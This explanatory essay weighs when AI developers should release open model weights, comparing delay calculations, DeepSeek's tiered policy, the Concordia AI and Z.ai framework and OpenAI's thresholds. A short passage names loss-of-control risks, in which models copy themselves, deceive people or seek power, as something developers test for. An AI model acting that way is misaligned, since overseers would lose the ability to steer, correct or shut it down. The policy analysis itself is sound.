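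Both companies gave defenders access first. Anthropic could later extend the restricted period, remove a partner or tighten the safeguards on the general release, but Z.ai could do so only until 28 August.

However, Anthropic didn't fully control how long the head start lasted. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one test of complete exploits, and its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. That was still long enough for a full 90-day embargo, which two weeks would not have been. Glasswing's partners had time to find a flaw, fix it and deliver the update before comparable weights were free to download.

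Under restricted access, somebody has to choose which defenders get the model, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not be on the list. General-access models may also refuse to help. Cornelißen mentions a commercial model that declined to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. On launch day, Z.ai made this case for publication, arguing that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. Anyone can use GLM-5.3 for defence, but attackers received it on the same day, and defenders usually need longer to repair a system than attackers need to break into one.

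### When a delay is worth having

A delay can help in two ways. It can produce information that changes the developer's decision, and it can give defenders time to prepare. The earlier rule for when testing is worth the wait needs two more terms to cover both:

*p* × *q* × *a* × *H* + *D* > *m* × *b*

As before, *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* is the chance that the tests reveal it, *H* is the harm avoided by keeping such a model private, and *m* × *b* is the benefits the public loses during the delay. The new term *a* is the chance that the developer would act on a bad result, and *D* is the harm defenders prevent by using the delay well. If the developer will publish on the announced day regardless, *a* is zero, and only *D* can justify the wait.

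| Model | Stage before the weights were public | What it produced | Could the developer still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Nine months, with smaller versions public | Studies of credibility, propaganda and detection | Yes, though a copy appeared first |
| LLaMA | One week, with approved researchers | Almost nothing | No, because others had the weights |
| gpt-oss | 25 days of further private testing | Results from hostile retraining | Yes |
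| Kimi K3 | 11 days as a hosted service | A public test by two governments | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 days as a hosted service | Some time to fix flaws, but no published safety results | Yes, but it had announced a date |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted access, with no plan to publish | A head start for selected defenders | Yes |

Moonshot did not present its eleven-day delay in releasing Kimi K3's weights as a safety measure, but UK AISI and CAISI used it to publish a test of the model. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 was longer and explicitly about safety, yet the public learned less from it about the model's risks. The value of a delay depends on whether capable outsiders can test the model during it and publish what they find.

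A fixed date can be useful because it gives maintainers a deadline and prevents a temporary restriction from becoming permanent, which people who rely on open models reasonably fear. But a date can be combined with a condition. Z.ai could have promised to publish GLM-5.3 once maintainers had fixed 90% of the critical and high-severity flaws in its register, or after 90 days if they were slower. The 90-day limit would have kept one neglected project from blocking the release indefinitely, and anyone could have followed progress on a website Z.ai had already built.

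## How developers decide whether to publish weights

A developer with a finished model can publish its weights now or keep them private and test for longer. As before, testing for *m* months is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *m* × *b*

Suppose the chance of danger, *p*, is 0.02 and the chance that tests would reveal it, *q*, is 0.5. The avoidable harm, *H*, is $1 billion, and the benefit lost each month, *b*, is $4 million. The expected harm avoided by testing, *pqH*, is then $10 million, so a delay of up to 2.5 months is worth it.

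### How long to keep testing

The best delay is usually shorter than the longest one that pays, because early tests tend to find the most. Suppose each month of testing halves the chance of missing a danger:

| Months of testing | Chance of revealing a danger | Expected harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 75% | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 17.5 | 12 | 5.5 |
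| 5 | 97% | 19.4 | 20 | −0.6 |

Testing for two months is best. A third month would avoid another 2.5 units of expected harm but lose 4 units of benefit, and testing for five months would be slightly worse than not testing at all.

This calculation depends on estimates that nobody can make with confidence. The limit is 2.5 months if *p* is 2%, but about a week if *p* is 0.2% and 25 months if it is 20%. If *p* is 2% but there is only an even chance that the developer would act on a bad result, the limit falls to 1.25 months.

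### When a rival has already published

Developers often argue that there is no point in waiting once a rival has released an equally capable model. The rival's release does reduce the harm a delay can avoid, because some attackers would use the rival's model anyway. But it also reduces the benefit lost by waiting, because the public can use that model too. If a share *h* of the avoidable harm and a share *g* of the monthly benefit remain, then:

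longest worthwhile delay = 2.5 months × *h* ÷ *g*

| After the rival's release | Harm still avoidable (*h*) | Benefit still lost (*g*) | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall equally | 40% | 40% | 2.5 months |
| Harm falls more | 20% | 50% | 1 month |
| Benefit falls more | 50% | 20% | 6.25 months |

A rival's release weakens the case for delay only if it reduces the added harm of publishing now more than it reduces the added benefit. This is plausible when the rival's weights are public and attackers already know how to use them. If the rival's model is closed and well guarded, most customers can use it but attackers get little from it, so the case for delay may become stronger. However, a closed model is a poor substitute for hospitals, researchers and others who need to run a model on their own machines.

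### DeepSeek's three tiers

Since developers can't estimate these numbers reliably, some use rules that sort models by how dangerous they appear. DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules on 3 December 2026. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but no longer treats every model as suitable for publication.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do in each area, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people or seek power.

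Knowing what a model tends to do is useful for a hosted service but less reassuring for published weights, because anyone who fine-tunes the model can change how it behaves.

DeepSeek approves its hosted service and its weights separately, so it may approve a model for the website but not for download. Before publishing any weights, it tests the model in all four areas without the filters that run on its servers. This improves on testing the model only with those filters, but it doesn't show what the model could do after hostile retraining.

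The company then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and assigns it a tier:

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
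| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line marks an outcome that the developer considers unacceptable. DeepSeek refers to the red lines in a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

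DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area, which is sensible because a model with mediocre average scores could still be exceptionally good at biology. 程 adds that the company records each possible harm's severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its source, how much the release adds to the risk, and how much the harm contributes to the cumulative risk. Likelihood and severity correspond roughly to *p* and *H*. If DeepSeek sets a limit on the cumulative figure, it could help address a baseline that rises with every release.

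GLM-5.3 shows roughly how strict the tiers are. It would have been L2 for cyberattacks when it came out, because it was the best open-weight model at hacking but trailed the closed frontier by about four months. DeepSeek's committee could therefore have approved it without finding that it had the safety margin L3 requires. As long as open-weight models remain a few months behind, even the most capable of them will usually fall under L2.

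L1 is the weakest part of the policy. If the strongest open-weight model is already dangerous, a slightly weaker one is also dangerous, yet DeepSeek could publish it under L1 without a red-line analysis or committee approval. The company has a general rule against releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the analysis most likely to discover such a risk begins only at L2.

A model can also change tier while its weights stay the same. Suppose DeepSeek withholds an L3 model in January. It might become L2 in March, when a better closed model appears, and L1 in June, when another company publishes stronger weights.

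### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues also adopts the general framework's red lines, but it puts more weight on the world into which a model is released. It considers four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, for what purpose, and with what oversight.
- Threat source: what could trigger harm, including attackers, human error and faults in the model itself.
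- Enabling capability: what the model could do without safeguards, including after a well-resourced group has fine-tuned it.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better computer security or checks on orders for DNA.

A model crosses the threshold when the danger from its environment, threats and capability exceeds what society can absorb. Assessors judge these three dimensions and society's resilience together instead of scoring each one. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in another. Open weights become available in every country at once, so a developer who assumes the defences of the best-prepared country will underestimate the harm elsewhere.

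Tse and colleagues argue that these differences call for lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. A simple calculation shows why:

highest tolerable success rate = successful attacks society can absorb ÷ attackers able to use the model

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a model for some kind of attack, and society can tolerate ten successful attacks a year. If a closed provider stops 90% of these people, the other 100 can use the model, and the highest tolerable success rate among them is 10%. With open weights, all 1,000 can use it, so that rate falls to 1%.

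The gap depends on how well the closed provider's safeguards work. If they stop only half of attackers, the limit for the closed model is 2%, not much higher than 1%. Better defences can raise both limits, and Tse and colleagues expect that thresholds for open-weight models might eventually rise if people use these models to find threats and build defences. Until then, a low threshold would also keep some useful models private.

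The framework then divides releases into three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even after others modify the model | Publish the weights with documentation and basic safety measures, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted people, or offer a hosted service while considering the weights |
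| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

The green zone's criteria apply even to versions of a model without refusals and versions that people have fine-tuned to cause harm, so a developer can't put a capable model there just because it refuses dangerous requests. Most difficult decisions will therefore be in the yellow zone.

Hosted access is the safest of the yellow-zone options, since the developer can still withdraw it. Controlled downloads are much riskier. Meta tried them with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within about a week.

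The framework does not list loss of control among the risks that openness makes worse, though its contributors promise to add it if new evidence supports doing so. Even with this omission, a model that crossed a red line for loss of control would be in the red zone.

DeepSeek's decision to assess loss of control for every release is the better choice, because a developer can switch off a misbehaving model on its own servers but not copies on other people's machines. The evidence that openness makes loss of control more likely is weak, but openness clearly makes it harder to respond, which is enough to justify the tests.

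The framework makes recommendations for developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to following them. It presents GLM-5.3 as an example of structured access, with the weights published only after safety evaluations were complete. The example is weak evidence that the approach works, because Z.ai helped write the framework and released GLM-5.3 without publishing the results of those evaluations.

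### Fixed levels and demonstrated safety

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company applied to gpt-oss, relies mainly on fixed levels of capability. A model that reaches the High level in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release. This nearly rules out releasing the weights of a High model, because the strongest safeguards run on OpenAI's servers and users can remove the rest.

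A clear advantage of a fixed level over DeepSeek's tiers is that a model rated High in January is still High in June, whatever other companies have published. But outsiders can check a model against a level only if the developer has published it, and OpenAI didn't publish its level for biology.

OpenAI has since set out broader risk-management measures that cover the whole period from training to deployment. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company announced them on 18 November and said it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards. A pause during training is particularly useful for open-weight models because the developer can still change the data, the safeguards or the release plan.

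Having a safety policy doesn't ensure that a company will publish its assessments. In 2025, Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues point out that the framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one. Meta now has a second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Tse and colleagues cite as an example of developers acknowledging that methods for monitoring models after release are still underdeveloped.

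Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose that developers publish a model only if they have credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Government institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods, since formal international standards take too long to write.

To decide whether to publish weights, developers can use a safety case, a form of structured argument that the UK AI Security Institute has developed. It combines a precise claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects the two. For an open-weight model, the claim might be that an attacker with $100,000 can't make it help a novice through a particular laboratory step. The evidence would include the results of hostile fine-tuning and trials with novices. Other experts could then challenge a specific claim instead of debating whether the model is "safe".

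| | DeepSeek | Concordia AI and Z.ai | OpenAI | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main yardstick | Other models, then red lines | Red lines and four dimensions | Fixed capability levels | Demonstrated safety |
| Who judges | An internal committee from L2 upwards | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models | The company, with advice from an internal group | The developer, using standards from public institutes |
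| What stops publication | No adequate margin at L3, or unacceptable remaining risk | A crossed red line | High capability without adequate safeguards | No credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated |

The proposal by Özcan and colleagues puts the burden of proof on the developer, which suits an irreversible decision. But no known safeguard reliably survives modification, so the developer of a model with seriously dangerous capabilities may have no way to provide the required evidence. The rule could then become a ban in practice. For weaker models, the developer can instead show that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

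### Who judges

DeepSeek's committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. If each team had one vote, security would have one of seven. Several of the other teams would have worked for months towards the release they were judging.

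The policy partly compensates for this by putting the people who evaluate models in a different part of the organisation from those who manage releases. This makes it harder for a product manager to influence a test result, although the committee can still decide that a bad result is acceptable.

Insiders know the model best, can act quickly, and have access to information that a company might not share with outsiders. A reasonable compromise would be to give one or two outside experts a permanent vote and let them publish a dissent. The developer could still overrule them, but the public would learn before anyone downloaded the weights that the decision was contested.

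DeepSeek has already commissioned one independent assessment, from Concordia AI. If it commissioned one before each L2 or L3 release, its committee would have evidence from outside the company.

### What counts as a sufficient margin

DeepSeek will publish L3 weights only if the remaining risk is far enough below the red line. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analyses of this margin. 程 says the whole industry still has to work out how to quantify the margin.

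A developer could start with something like this:

margin = red line − (modified model's score + measurement error + allowance for later improvement)

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and experts agree that a model able to complete 80 of them would cross the red line. After hostile fine-tuning, the developer's model completes 40, which leaves a gap of 40 points. The measurement error is about 10 points. If the developer allows another 10 points for better tools and training methods after release, the remaining margin is about 20 points. If it allows 30, the margin is about zero.

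An allowance of 30 points is plausible, since GLM-5.3 scored that much higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench about two months later. The choice of allowance can therefore matter more than the test result, and if a committee keeps it private, the public has to take the most uncertain part of the calculation on trust.

The red line is also hard to place because it describes an outcome, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and somebody has to decide which test score corresponds to that outcome. Experts could easily disagree by more than 10 points. A developer can deal with this by using several tests and requiring a margin on each, though that would also delay some harmless models.

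### What follows a breach

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Switching versions may be easiest, since a developer often has several. Removing a capability is much less dependable, because further training can sometimes bring it back.

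If DeepSeek published an L2 model without committee approval, it would breach its own internal policy. The same committee supervises that policy, and the company can rewrite it. A regulator could act only if the release also broke a law such as the EU AI Act.

Model cards provide a modest check on DeepSeek's risk assessments. DeepSeek promises to use each card to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, and summarise the test results and reasons for release. Outsiders can compare those results with their own tests of the weights. If a card rated a model L1 in hacking but independent testers found it to be the strongest open-weight model in that area, DeepSeek would have to explain the discrepancy. This check would be more useful if DeepSeek published the card several weeks before the weights.

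### After a mistaken release

If a developer or regulator discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues advise moving to "ecosystem-level responses", meaning measures by hosting sites, companies that use the model, and others besides the developer.

| Measure | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the download page and removing copies from large sites | Fewer new users | Existing copies and private sharing |
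| Asking cloud companies to check customers or stop hosting the model | Fewer attackers with enough hardware | Smaller versions run on private machines |
| Tracing altered versions through marks or patterns in the weights | Easier removal and investigation | A skilled person can remove or disguise the marks |
| Watching for similar abuse on closed services | Early signs of what attackers are trying | It reveals nothing about most private use |
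| Sharing test results and incident reports with defenders | Faster repairs | Repairs take time, and some systems never get them |
| Publishing a safer version | Protection for cooperative users | Attackers keep the old one |

Speed matters most for the first measure. People had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times within five days of release. Many of those downloads were probably repeats, but even a takedown on the sixth day would have left many copies in circulation.

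Restrictions on hosting should work better for the very largest models, because few people can run a model that takes up more than a terabyte, and cloud companies keep customer records. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Access to powerful chips is an obvious candidate, but restricting it becomes less effective as people compress the model or distil its abilities into a smaller one.

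Licences offer less protection. DeepSeek lists licence and acceptable-use terms among the release measures in its policy, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. When a developer restricts uses, people who upload altered versions of the model often leave out the restrictions.

The developer should prepare these measures before publication. It could agree on emergency contacts with hosting sites, put identifying marks in the weights and decide who would warn defenders. If they could still prevent 30% of the harm after a mistaken release, waiting would avoid 30% less harm, and the 2.5-month limit would fall to 1.75 months. A developer who wants to publish sooner therefore has a good reason to prepare them.

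### Commercial pressure

The delay calculation so far has counted harm and benefit to everyone. A company has different incentives, because it loses customers during a delay but pays for only part of any harm. Suppose it would bear 5% of the harm and lose 2 in profit each month:

longest delay that pays for the company = 0.02 × 0.5 × (0.05 × 1,000) ÷ 2 = 0.25 months

The company would wait about a week, although the public would benefit from a delay of up to 2.5 months. Fines and damage to its reputation would make the company bear more of the harm. If a rival were about to release a model, the company would lose more profit by waiting.

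刘 doubts that companies will strictly follow their own safety commitments when these conflict with their commercial interests. However, the same article reports that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. OpenAI also delayed gpt-oss for safety tests in 2025. Companies can evidently tolerate delays of weeks or months, but these decisions don't show what they would do if a test ruled out ever publishing a model.

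Publishing weights can benefit a developer commercially because it encourages other companies to build on the model and can increase demand for the developer's other products. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper competition from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models customers can adapt and run themselves. If DeepSeek withheld its best weights, it would give up part of that advantage.

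The Chinese government could lead developers either to publish weights or to withhold them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for greater awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance these aims. A developer might therefore publish a borderline model quickly, before the rules tighten, or withhold it to avoid prompting stricter rules.

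Developers apply different safety standards, which makes the pressure worse. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues contrast this with DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model that scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous. But a company that holds a model back for safety can't be sure its rivals will apply the same test.

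Under DeepSeek's tiers, a model that exceeds the best open-weight model faces the L2 checks, but a developer that waits for a rival to publish something stronger can release the same model as L1. This gives a cautious developer a reason not to be first. A single developer with no such policy can also lower the requirements for everyone who uses similar tiers by publishing a stronger model. A fixed red line that applied at every tier would remove these effects, and several developers could adopt the same one without agreeing on anything else.
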